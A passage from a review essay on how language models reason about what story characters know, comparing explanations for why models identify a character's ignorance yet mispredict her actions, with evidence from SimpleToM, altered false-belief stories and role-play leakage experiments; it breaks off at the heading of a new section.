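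The third is a causal role inside the model. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

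The important test in Mary's case would be to alter the model's internal record of what she knows, then ask the model what she believes and what she will do. If only the answer about her belief changed, the model would be using that record to report her belief but not to predict her behavior.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this kind of separation in a task that didn't require reasoning about other minds. GPT-oss-20B had to navigate a small grid and pick up a key to open a door. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move available given that belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model moved at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the probes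 located the model less accurately after it reasoned, so a more precise record of its position doesn't explain the improvement.

The estimates of value were rough, and those for moves made without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text, but changing the activations directly gave them only limited control over its moves. The model may still have used the information in its activations, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of it, but the result shows that reading information from a model is much easier than establishing that the model acts on it.

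### What the four explanations predict

The four explanations differ on which ability is missing, if any, and on what should fix the problem.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Missing or unused ability | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow pattern matching | In the belief answer, which doesn't come from an inferred belief | Missing: inferring beliefs | Belief answers fail when the wording or story template changes, and an awareness cue helps little |
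| Omniscient default | In the standpoint from which the model answers | Unused: answering from the character's standpoint | Wrong answers fit the hidden fact, and an awareness cue helps a lot |
| Pragmatic misreading | In the interpretation of the question | Unused: inferring beliefs and applying them | Clearer wording helps, even if it doesn't mention awareness |
| Failure of composition | In the step from belief to behavior | Missing when the model answers at once, but perhaps available when it writes out its steps | The model gets each step right separately, and a belief reminder or chain of thought helps |

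Some of these predictions overlap. An awareness cue also indicates what the asker is interested in, so it should help with a misread question as well as with an omniscient default. A belief reminder could help under any of the four explanations, because even a model that can't infer beliefs might use one stated in its prompt. Experiments are more informative when the explanations predict different results, as they do when a question is reworded without mentioning awareness.

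A failure of composition can explain scores far below 50% only if something also biases the model toward the wrong answer. An omniscient default would create that bias, and the two could operate together.

van Duijn and colleagues offer three candidate explanations for the related gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The capacity may be missing, it may be present but not deployed spontaneously, or the model may represent beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. The missing capacity corresponds roughly to shallow pattern matching, and the missing connection to a failure of composition. The omniscient default and pragmatic misreading are both ways in which a model might not deploy a capacity it has. The three-way list doesn't separate them, although they call for different remedies.

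van Duijn and colleagues think the evidence favors a capacity that models don't deploy spontaneously. They cite work by Elif Akata and colleagues on a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but kept choosing its own favorite, until the researchers had it state a prediction before each move. Its coordination then improved significantly. Riemer and colleagues tried the same method on other models and found that a large gap remained.

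Akata's result is also compatible with a missing connection, because a prediction written into the prompt may supply the connection that the model couldn't make internally. Van Duijn and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether models use their representations of beliefs when they act.

They suggest that a model may draw on what it has learned about other minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. They note that models sometimes apply false-belief reasoning to a story that resembles a classic false-belief test, even though the character's belief is true. This is weak support, because a model that relied on shallow pattern matching would be expected to make the same mistake.

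Van Duijn and colleagues say the decisive experiment for models that act would be to alter the beliefs a model represents while it plays a cooperative game such as Hanabi. As far as they know, no one has done this. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own. Good play depends on what the other players know, but nobody asks the model about it.

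## The view that correct belief answers come from shallow pattern matching

A model may answer that Mary isn't aware of the mold without working out what she can see. If it produced that answer by shallow pattern matching, it has no inferred belief to use when predicting what she will do. The explicit-to-applied gap would then reflect how easy the belief questions are, rather than difficulty in predicting behavior from beliefs.

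This view alone doesn't explain why models score far below 50% when choosing actions, because a model that merely guessed wouldn't score that low. Its defenders also have to claim that models choose actions by a shortcut, perhaps by picking the option that best matches the most striking fact in the story.

### A constant answer gets full marks

Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact, so a program that ignored the stories and always printed "no" would get all 1,147 belief questions right. Each story states a surprising fact in its first sentence and shows the main character acting in its second, so a model could also answer correctly by assuming that the person in the second sentence doesn't know the fact in the first. The wording of the question may also help, since people seldom ask whether someone is "likely to be aware" of something when the answer is obviously yes.

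Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a robot that could pass the mirror test without recognizing itself. In this test, researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and watch whether the animal touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The test might still be a good one for animals.

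The correct answer to every SimpleToM belief question is "no", so a model's accuracy on these questions is the rate at which it answers "no". Some of the differences that Gu and colleagues report between small models' scores look more like differences in how often the models answer "no" than differences in understanding. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. It would be odd if the smaller model were so much better at working out what people know, especially as it was worse at predicting what they do. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, GPT-oss-20B got every belief question right, but a model that always answered "no" would get the same score.

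This is an inference from the design of the test. It means that a high belief score can't establish that a model inferred anything, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers "no" out of habit rather than because it is correct. Not all models lean toward "no" by default, since GPT-3.5 got only 36.5% of these questions right and so must have answered "yes" to most of them.

SimpleToM's stories are a good argument against keyword matching, but a model could still get the belief question right in all ten situations, without any common sense, by always answering "no". The stories leave out words like "see" and "notice", so a reader has to know that a Pringles can is opaque, that a shopper can't test a drug at the counter and that a student on another floor can't witness cheating. The reasons for the character's ignorance also vary so much that a model without a constant answer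 would need either many separate shortcuts or some general grasp of what people can perceive. To rule out a constant "no", an experimenter has to change a story so that the character does know, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Researchers began making such changes to older false-belief tests in 2023. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 performed about as well on these tests as a nine-year-old. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when completing a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

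Ullman argues that a failure like this should outweigh a good average. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorized some answers without learning how to multiply, so we shouldn't average the results and credit it with more than 99% success.

GPT-3.5 did better on a second sentence about the same transparent bag, which says that Sam is delighted to have found it and has the model fill in what she loves eating. It gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. In all eight of Ullman's altered stories, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability when the sentence was about what the character believes than when it was about what she loves eating or where he will look. These characters know the truth, or at least have good reason to, and with them the model did worse on belief than on the questions that apply it, which reverses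 the explicit-to-applied gap. A model that favors "unaware" whenever a question mentions belief, and the facts whenever it mentions action, would show the usual gap with ignorant characters and the reverse with knowledgeable ones.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to a larger set of stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. In one kind of altered story, the object rests on top of a container instead of inside it, so a character who comes back can see where it has gone. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original stories right but none of this kind of altered story. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, got 71.4% of the same altered stories right.

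As OpenAI's models improved on the original stories, they got worse at this altered version. That would make sense if the newer models were better at recognizing the classic plot and more likely to give its usual ending. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict the surprising version of a story because people rarely write down the uneventful one, in which everybody knows where everything is. But models don't always give the usual ending, since most of the newer ones did well on simple stories in which a container was correctly labeled, perhaps because the right answer was usually the last item mentioned.

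### Missing common sense

A model might also fail an altered story because it misses some ordinary fact about the world. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) by adding the missing steps to the story a few words at a time. In their example, a transparent container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model is then asked whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 14 stories of this kind, with 20 answers to each version.

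| What the story adds | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20.4 |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40.4 |
| She looks at it and recognizes what it says | 27.1 |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 55.7 |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 89.6 |

GPT-4 apparently understood the word "transparent", because spelling out its meaning made no difference. It needed to be told that Anna recognizes what she is looking at. Pi and colleagues used the versions with "what it says" and "visualizes" to check whether a longer story or any mention of Anna's mind would help as much, and neither did. They conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at ice cream will recognize it, and that it was doing more than matching patterns. A model that was only matching the story to the misleading-label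 plot would have kept answering "jam".

However, the wording that worked nearly states the answer. Once a story says that Anna recognizes the contents, GPT-4 no longer has to infer what she knows and only has to use it. The "visualizes" version also raised accuracy by 15 points over the version that only mentions looking, although someone can visualize an object without identifying it, so some of the improvement must come from drawing attention to the inside of the container.

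Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, accept the common-sense explanation and attribute the errors to models' limited knowledge of the world, since language models learn about transparent bags only from text. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, warn more generally that altered stories also require reasoning other than theory of mind, so a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to belief.

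GPT-4 did badly at inferring that Anna knows what is in a clear container, but on SimpleToM it was almost perfect at inferring that Mary doesn't know what is in an opaque one. Both inferences depend on whether a person can see into the container, so the difference is hard to explain if GPT-4 lacks common sense. A bias toward "doesn't know" would explain both results more simply. The results aren't strictly comparable, though, because the questions took different forms and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed.

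### Pairs of true and false beliefs

Balanced tests remove the advantage of such a leaning, because a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50% if the character knows the truth in half the stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 such stories based on 12 plots. In one plot, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either while Ed watches or without him seeing. The last sentence says either where Ed thinks the keys are or where he goes to get them, but stops before naming the place. The researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to "hall" and "study" as the next word. The "thinks" version serves as a belief question and the "goes" version as an applied question.

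Of the 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested, 14 reliably shifted toward the right place when the story changed what Ed knew. The best models got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with 82.7% for people. A model that always gave the same answer couldn't reach 74.5%, so these models must have responded to some difference between the versions. They may have responded only to the words "watches" and "doesn't see", the kind of trigger words that SimpleToM leaves out.

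Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 stories to 17 open models. They looked most closely at the OLMo 2 family, whose public training data let them check that the stories weren't in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three OLMo 2 models at the end of pre-training, before any training to follow instructions. Each figure for a single kind of belief covers 48 stories, and the last column averages the two.

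| Model and wording | False belief | True belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "thinks" | 56.2 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| 7B, "goes" | 4.2 | 100.0 | 52.1 |
| 13B, "thinks" | 93.8 | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| 13B, "goes" | 54.2 | 89.6 | 71.9 |
| 32B, "thinks" | 97.9 | 35.4 | 66.7 |
| 32B, "goes" | 83.3 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

Over the false-belief and true-belief stories together, the 13B and 32B models do better with "goes" than with "thinks". In most of the true-belief stories, where Ed watched Seana move the keys, both models answer that he is wrong about where they are. On the false-belief stories alone, the 13B model has an explicit-to-applied gap of 40 points, so it seems to identify Ed's belief very well but to be unable to predict where he will go. For both models, the gap on false-belief stories is an artifact of testing only characters who are wrong. The 7B model, by contrast, does somewhat better with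 "thinks" even when both kinds of story count.

The leaning probably comes from how people use the word "thinks". We tend to say that Ed "thinks" the keys are in the hall when he might be mistaken, and that he "knows" it when he is right. A model that learned this from text may treat "thinks" as a sign that Ed is wrong. To test this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues isolated the difference between the internal activations of an instruction-trained OLMo 2 7B when the sentence said "thinks" and when it said "goes". Adding this difference to the activations for "goes" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones, much as the word "thinks" does.

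Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" also makes human readers more likely to attribute a false belief, and that the effect is about as strong in people as in the typical model. So this tendency doesn't prove that a reader lacks a theory of mind. It becomes a problem when it outweighs the rest of the story, as it seems to in the 13B model.

It is unclear how much of this applies to SimpleToM. Its belief questions ask whether a character is "aware" of a fact, a word that doesn't hint that the fact is false. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that instruction training, which most of the models in the SimpleToM tests have had, weakens the effect of the wording, although further training for reasoning strengthens it. Larger models were better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, which fits the trend Shapira and colleagues saw in OpenAI's models. Scores on stories about ignorant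 characters can therefore rise because models lean more toward answering that a character doesn't know something, even if they are no better at telling who knows what.

### Whether inferred beliefs and predicted actions fit together

A model could tell knowledgeable characters from ignorant ones and still have no general understanding of how beliefs lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for that understanding, using two sets of situations with the same logical structure. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either one, but he has a belief about what each holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. In MovieWorld, someone at a film festival chooses between a screening in 5 minutes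 and another in 90, with beliefs about whether each film is action, romance or both. In both worlds, the character should accept the longer walk or wait only if they believe the nearer option has nothing they like.

In each world, GPT-4o's predictions matched rules that combine beliefs, desires and costs better than they matched simpler rules that leave one of these out. This match is less impressive in ContainerWorld, where the box is the right answer 85% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds was also only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred the belief behind an action, but only 0.18 when it inferred the desire.

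The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o's inferences agreed with its own predictions. Suppose that Jason likes only apples and crosses the room to the basket, and GPT-4o infers what he believes about the box. If the researchers then state that Jason holds this belief and ask what he will do, GPT-4o should predict that he will cross the room, even if a person would have inferred a different belief. In a stricter check, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate from GPT-4o's action predictions how probable each belief should be after a given action, and compared the results with the probabilities GPT-4o gave when asked. GPT-4o fell well short of full consistency on both checks. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it has no single causal model linking mental states to behavior.

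This evidence gives the pattern-matching view only partial support. Inferences about beliefs carried over between the two worlds better than anything else did, which is surprising if they come from shallow pattern matching. A model that infers beliefs properly but fails to connect them to behavior would also show a mismatch between the beliefs it infers and the actions it predicts. And the two worlds aren't perfectly equivalent. An extra wait of 85 minutes is a much bigger nuisance than a 50-step walk, so a sensible reader might answer some of the paired questions differently.

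At least one newer model behaves in a way that a fixed leaning can't explain. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock, paper, scissors, with the moves renamed as letters, against programs that used different depths of reasoning to predict their opponent's moves. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its own reasoning to each program and did better than the human players. However, it could learn from a record of its opponent's moves, and it never had to work out what someone could or couldn't see.

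### Giving Mary the knowledge

The balanced stories about Ed contain trigger words, and the SimpleToM stories are all about characters who don't know the key fact. A decisive test would need SimpleToM's indirect wording, with some characters who know the key fact and some who don't. For example, the chips could come in a clear tub with green mold visible through the side, or Mary could open the can and look in before she goes to the cashier. The right answers would then be that she is aware of the mold, that she will report it, and that paying for the chips would have been unreasonable. The annotators for Gu and colleagues already did much of the work for such a test when they checked what each character would do if they somehow found out.

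Suppose one model always says Mary is unaware and predicts her actions from the facts in the story. A second model infers what she knows but still predicts her actions from the facts. A third infers what she knows and uses it to predict her actions.

| Model | Belief, Mary unaware | Belief, Mary aware | Action, Mary unaware | Action, Mary aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "unaware" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
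| Infers her belief but ignores it | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Infers her belief and uses it | Right | Right | Right | Right |

When Mary is unaware, the model that always gives the same answer can't be distinguished from the model that ignores the belief it has inferred. Their answers differ only on the belief question when Mary is aware. The shallow view predicts that models with high belief scores will often get that question wrong, while the other three explanations predict that they will mostly get it right.

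The new stories would need their own controls. If Mary knew about the mold in every story where she opens something and looks inside, a model could answer correctly by matching those words, so in some stories she should open her purse and look inside that instead. Other stories should state that she notices the mold. A model that answers correctly only in those may be failing to infer what people can see, as GPT-4 did with the ice cream, whereas a model that still answers that she is unaware is not using what the story states. Shapira and colleagues recommend giving credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

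Even if a model passed, it might not have a mechanism specifically for minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one such task to a general capacity for detecting divergence, which might also detect that an old photograph no longer matches the scene it shows. But a model that detects the difference between what Mary knows and what is in the can has information it could use to predict her behavior, even if it detects that difference by general means.

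## The view that models default to an all-knowing narrator's standpoint

A model might infer that Mary doesn't know about the mold and still predict that she will report it, because it answers the question about her behavior using everything in the story rather than only what she knows. If this explanation, the omniscient default, is right, models can infer beliefs but mostly don't use that ability unless a question prompts them to.

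### How the default would produce wrong answers

SimpleToM's story about Mary opens with the mold, so the model calculates every later word from text that includes it. The mold is also the most striking detail, since moldy chips could lead to a complaint, a refund or a sick customer, while the rest of the story is a routine trip to the supermarket. When the model predicts what Mary will do next, the mold seems like the most useful fact. The question includes no instruction to ignore it, and one of the two answer options matches it.

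To answer the belief question, a model has to judge whether Mary is "likely to be aware" of the mold, which it can hardly do without separating the mold's presence from her awareness of it. But models receive the behavior question without the belief question or their answer to it, so they lack that cue to consider her awareness.

A model that always answered this way would get every applied question wrong, and one that did so in nine stories out of ten would score about 10%. This explanation therefore predicts scores far below guessing. It also accounts for the verdicts, since buying the chips looks like a mistake to someone who knows about the mold, and the model therefore calls it unreasonable.

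GPT-4o's answer about Emily's toolbox shows what this can look like when a model writes out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step. It first noted that the toolbox contains a venomous snake, then that the neighbor sees Emily carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Both points are correct, and the second was all it needed, since the neighbor sees only a toolbox. But GPT-4o then said that the neighbor's main concern would be safety. It described how the neighbor would act "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, without saying how the neighbor could have found out, and rejected the option of helping Emily because the neighbor might get bitten.

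The risk of a bite gives the reader a good reason to avoid the toolbox, but the neighbor doesn't know about the snake. GPT-4o's answer did not address whether the neighbor knew. When the prompt told it to think about who was aware of what, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor had no knowledge of the snake.

One piece of written reasoning is limited evidence. GPT-4o chose the same wrong option when it answered immediately, so the reasoning may just justify an answer it would have given anyway.

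### Why fiction might teach it

Language models learn by predicting the next words of existing text, and the narrator of a story usually knows more than its characters. Writers also choose what to mention, so if a story opens with a venomous snake in a toolbox, the snake will probably matter later. In real life, a neighbor is likely to help carry the toolbox without anything else happening, but a story is unlikely to go that way. A model that has learned what tends to come next in stories could easily give too much weight to the snake.

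Zhang (2026) suggests something similar in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. Fiction writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that the characters don't notice. Continuing a scene with all the facts in view would then be a more familiar task for a model than holding some of them back.

But fiction should also teach models that characters don't always know what the narrator knows, because many plots depend on it. A model that expected Romeo to know that Juliet was alive would be bad at predicting the end of the play. Models could still default to the narrator's standpoint if they learned to expect ignorance only when they see signs of it, such as a character leaving the room or a letter going astray. Mary's story has no such signs. Zhang didn't vary what models read during training, though, so this account of where the default comes from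 is untested.

### Characters who repeat what they can't hear

Zhang's experiments test the default in role-play, where a language model speaks as a character in a game or simulation. The software keeps a record of the scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. The model usually receives the whole record, so it has information that its character doesn't.

In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks what the mechanics said. The character should not know, but Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had the character answer that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

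Zhang calls this the curse of knowledge, after a human bias described in Birch and Bloom's *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), in which adults who know how an event turned out find it harder to reason about the beliefs of someone who doesn't. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014) and estimated the effect at less than half its original size.

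A model might mention the warehouse by guessing, since a warehouse is a sensible place to look for things. Zhang therefore wrote 480 scenes and gave each one a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one version someone says that the glove is in the church, and in the other that the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang then calculated:

*Net use = share of replies that name the scene's own object or place − share that name the twin's.*

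If a model guessed, mentioning the church equally often in both versions, its gains in one would cancel its losses in the other. Net use reaches 100 percentage points only if every reply uses the fact hidden in its own scene and none uses the fact hidden in the other version.

The main tests covered 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Average net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies happened to name the hidden object or place.

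Zhang also showed each model the same scene and asked, outside the role-play, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes where models answered correctly, so misunderstanding the character's limits can't explain the leak. In some replies, the character claims not to understand the speech but still uses its content. One character mentions an envelope and continues, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

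These correct answers are harder to dismiss than the ones on SimpleToM. In a second set of scenes, Zhang tested four models both on versions where the character could perceive the event and on versions where the character couldn't. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, and all four models did much better. However, the record explicitly states whether the character can hear the speech, so the models didn't have to infer it. The experiment shows models ignoring a limit they can report, which isn't quite the same as ignoring a belief they have inferred.

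There is also a simpler explanation for some of the leak. When a companion asks "What did they say?", the answer is in the prompt, and a model trained to answer questions might supply it without taking anyone's standpoint. Net use was highest for that question, at 82 points, but it was still 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next. In a further test, four of the models had to choose which of two places the character would search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other raised the share of choices for its new location by 49 to 63 points. In this test, the hidden fact changed what the character did, as the mold does in SimpleToM.

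### Writing as the character or as the author

If a model leaks because it continues the scene from an all-knowing standpoint, it should leak about as often whether it speaks as the character or writes the character's line as the scene's author. Zhang tested both versions and a third in which the model described the scene as a narrator. All three used the question that produces the most leaks, so the role-play figures are higher than the earlier averages.

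| Who the model writes as | Net use, unknown language | Net use, speech out of earshot |
|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 |
| The author, writing the character's line | 76 | 81 |
| A narrator describing the scene | 95 | 97 |

The author's figures are only six points below the character's, as expected if models default to an all-knowing narrator's standpoint. The narrator's figures are a check that the models could find and understand the hidden content, since a narrator is free to reveal it.

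This is weaker support than it may seem. A competent author also knows that someone who doesn't speak Spanish can't repeat a Spanish conversation, so the correct line is the same whether the model writes as the character or as the author. The similar rates count against the idea that playing a role causes the leak, for example by leading the model to make the character helpful to the companion, but they don't show what does cause it. A model that copies relevant facts from its prompt, or one that can't infer "she doesn't know where the mirror is" from "she doesn't understand Spanish", would also leak about equally in both roles.

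Zhang also added a rule to the role-play prompt saying that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Net use fell by only about 20 points and stayed above 60, though the rule should have been enough if models merely needed a reason to leave the narrator's standpoint. The rule also made characters 9 points less likely to pass on things they had heard perfectly well. For many of these models, the problem seems harder to correct than the word "default" suggests.

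When Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and understand before they wrote the reply, net use fell by 65% on average. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, wrote clean lists, which left out the hidden information, and then leaked almost none of it in their replies. They evidently could write from the character's standpoint once they had set it out. Other models included the hidden information in their lists. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. A model that can't produce a clean list may lack part of the ability, and an unhelpful default doesn't fully explain its errors.

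### Removing the hidden fact

The most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact out of the model's input. Zhang replaced each event that the character couldn't perceive with what the character could observe. The model read that "Alex appears to put something away" instead of what Alex hid and where. Average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and characters were as willing as before to report what they did know. Their choices of where to search also stopped following the hidden fact.

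This solves the problem for a game designer whose software already tracks what each character perceives. It reveals less about the cause, because no model can repeat a fact it never received, so net use would fall to zero under any of the four explanations.

Leaving the fact in and marking it as unknown is more informative. Jeon and Lee (2026) did this in *PICTURE* by putting a phrase like "Liam does not know that" before each event a character missed in false-belief stories. Models did substantially better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones, even though the distracting event was still in the text. So these models can work around the hidden fact if they are told who doesn't know it. This fits the view that models default to an all-knowing standpoint, although the added phrase also spares the model some of the inference.

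Jeon and Lee then had models infer what the character did and didn't know before answering. They compared this with an older method, SimToM, in which the model first rewrites the story without the events that the character missed. On false-belief questions from BigToM, GPT-3.5 got 41% right with a plain prompt, 70% after removing the events and 86% with Jeon and Lee's method. They think that removal did worse partly because models sometimes delete the wrong events. The models they tested are old, but the comparison suggests that a model can answer for a character without first removing what the character doesn't know.

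The same tests suggest that asking about a belief doesn't always stop a model from defaulting to the all-knowing standpoint. FANToM contains conversations that one speaker leaves and later rejoins, with questions about what that speaker believes. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 got only 11% of its false-belief questions right. Jeon and Lee describe the usual mistake on false-belief questions as answering from the true state of the world. In some older models, then, the default seems to affect belief questions too, and the explicit-to-applied gap appears only once a model is good enough to avoid the default on those questions. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* gives a hint of this inside one model, where removing the signal that a belief differs from reality turned the model's attention to the object's real location.

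### Models that keep to the character's knowledge

Many of the best models hardly leak. Zhang tested six proprietary models and one large open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the question about what was said.

| Model | Net use, unknown language | Net use, speech out of earshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
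| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |

The proprietary models passed on what the character had heard and understood in about 99% of replies, so they weren't just withholding information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the main exception, and its net use for foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Reasoning helped the open-weight models much less. Across the seven that Zhang tested, it made no difference for foreign speech, and GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more after reasoning than before.

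Some language models can therefore avoid an all-knowing standpoint. The same proprietary models might still do poorly on SimpleToM, because Zhang's scenes state what the character can and can't perceive, whereas Mary's story leaves the reader to think of it. A model could learn to respect every limit stated in its prompt and still fail to look for unstated ones.

Models that leak little or no unheard speech can leak much more when the prompt changes. Gemma-4-31B never leaked any in one of Zhang's prompt formats. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, its net use rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. The system prompt had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, but a different description of the character raised its net use from 9 to 68 points. Combining four such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13.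 The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

None of these changes affects who can hear what. If a model takes the narrator's standpoint in one layout and the character's in another, the omniscient default doesn't explain why it switches. Someone defending the default could say that some layouts look more like a story and others more like a list of permissions. That might be true, but they would have to say in advance which layouts count as which, because otherwise the explanation would fit any result.

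The effect of size is also hard to interpret. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 83 at 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 at 12 billion, then dropped to 46 at 31 billion. We might expect the default to fade as models get better if it were simply a lack of ability, but larger models could learn it more thoroughly if it comes from text. A simpler possibility is that the smallest models don't leak the Spanish sentence because they can't do much with it. A low leak is a sign of good perspective-taking only in a model that reliably uses the same information when the character is allowed to know it.

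### Other stories about uninformed characters

Evidence from outside SimpleToM counts against the prediction that models will score far below chance. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, built a similar test from 500 stories that people had published online. In one story, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops out of Mark's sight, beside a badly injured person. The question is whether Mark will look for his dog or call 911.

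GPT-4o got 49% of these questions right, GPT-5.4 got 61% and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, got 69%. Two people who each answered 50 questions averaged 92%. The models have the problem this view describes, but no model scored below 47%, and the scores should have been much lower if the models reliably answered using everything in the story.

An accuracy near 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that it takes the narrator's standpoint in about half of the stories and the character's in the rest. The format may also matter, because Yang and colleagues had every model write out some reasoning before answering. Telling the models to focus on what the character knew raised accuracy by about 15 points on average, which is hard to explain if they were only guessing because they lacked the ability.

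Yang and colleagues also rewrote each story so that a character acts on something the character couldn't know, and asked models whether a story was consistent. A reader who shares the narrator's standpoint can easily miss such a mistake, because the character knows only what the reader knows. GPT-4o flagged 10% of the faulty stories and 8% of the sound ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The stories were about 600 words long, and people caught only 70% of the mistakes. Length wasn't the main obstacle for models, though, since pointing them to the two relevant events brought no clear improvement. They did better only when the prompt also told them to consider what the character could know.

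Birch and Bloom's experiment is even harder to reconcile with a general default. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot ran a version of it on OpenAI models, in a paper that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) published in *ToM4AI 2026*. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to another container and then rearranges all four. The model has to give the probability that Alice will look first in each container. This is an applied question because it is about what Alice will do, and the model has information that she doesn't.

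GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of almost 100% every time, so the violin's real location influenced it less than it influences people. The same model did far worse on SimpleToM's behavior questions. It may have recognized the violin setup, since about half of its written reasoning mentioned earlier research when it had to predict how people would answer.

GPT-4o did better when the story named the container that now held the violin, though it should have done worse if the hidden fact draws the model away from the character's standpoint. It gave the blue container about 77% when the story named the violin's container, and 43% when the story said only that the violin was in "another container". In the second case, it mostly spread its probabilities over the places where the violin could be, as though the question were about the violin rather than Alice.

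Yang and colleagues point out that stories like Alice's describe the world both before and after the move, which may prompt a model to choose between the two versions. Naming both containers would make the contrast clearer, which could be why it helped GPT-4o. Their own stories contain only a fixed fact that the character can't know. The same is true of Mary's story, where the chips were moldy from the start and the text never describes the ordinary can of chips she thinks she is buying. An omniscient default that operates mainly in such stories would fit the evidence better than one that operates everywhere.

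## The view that models misread what the question asks

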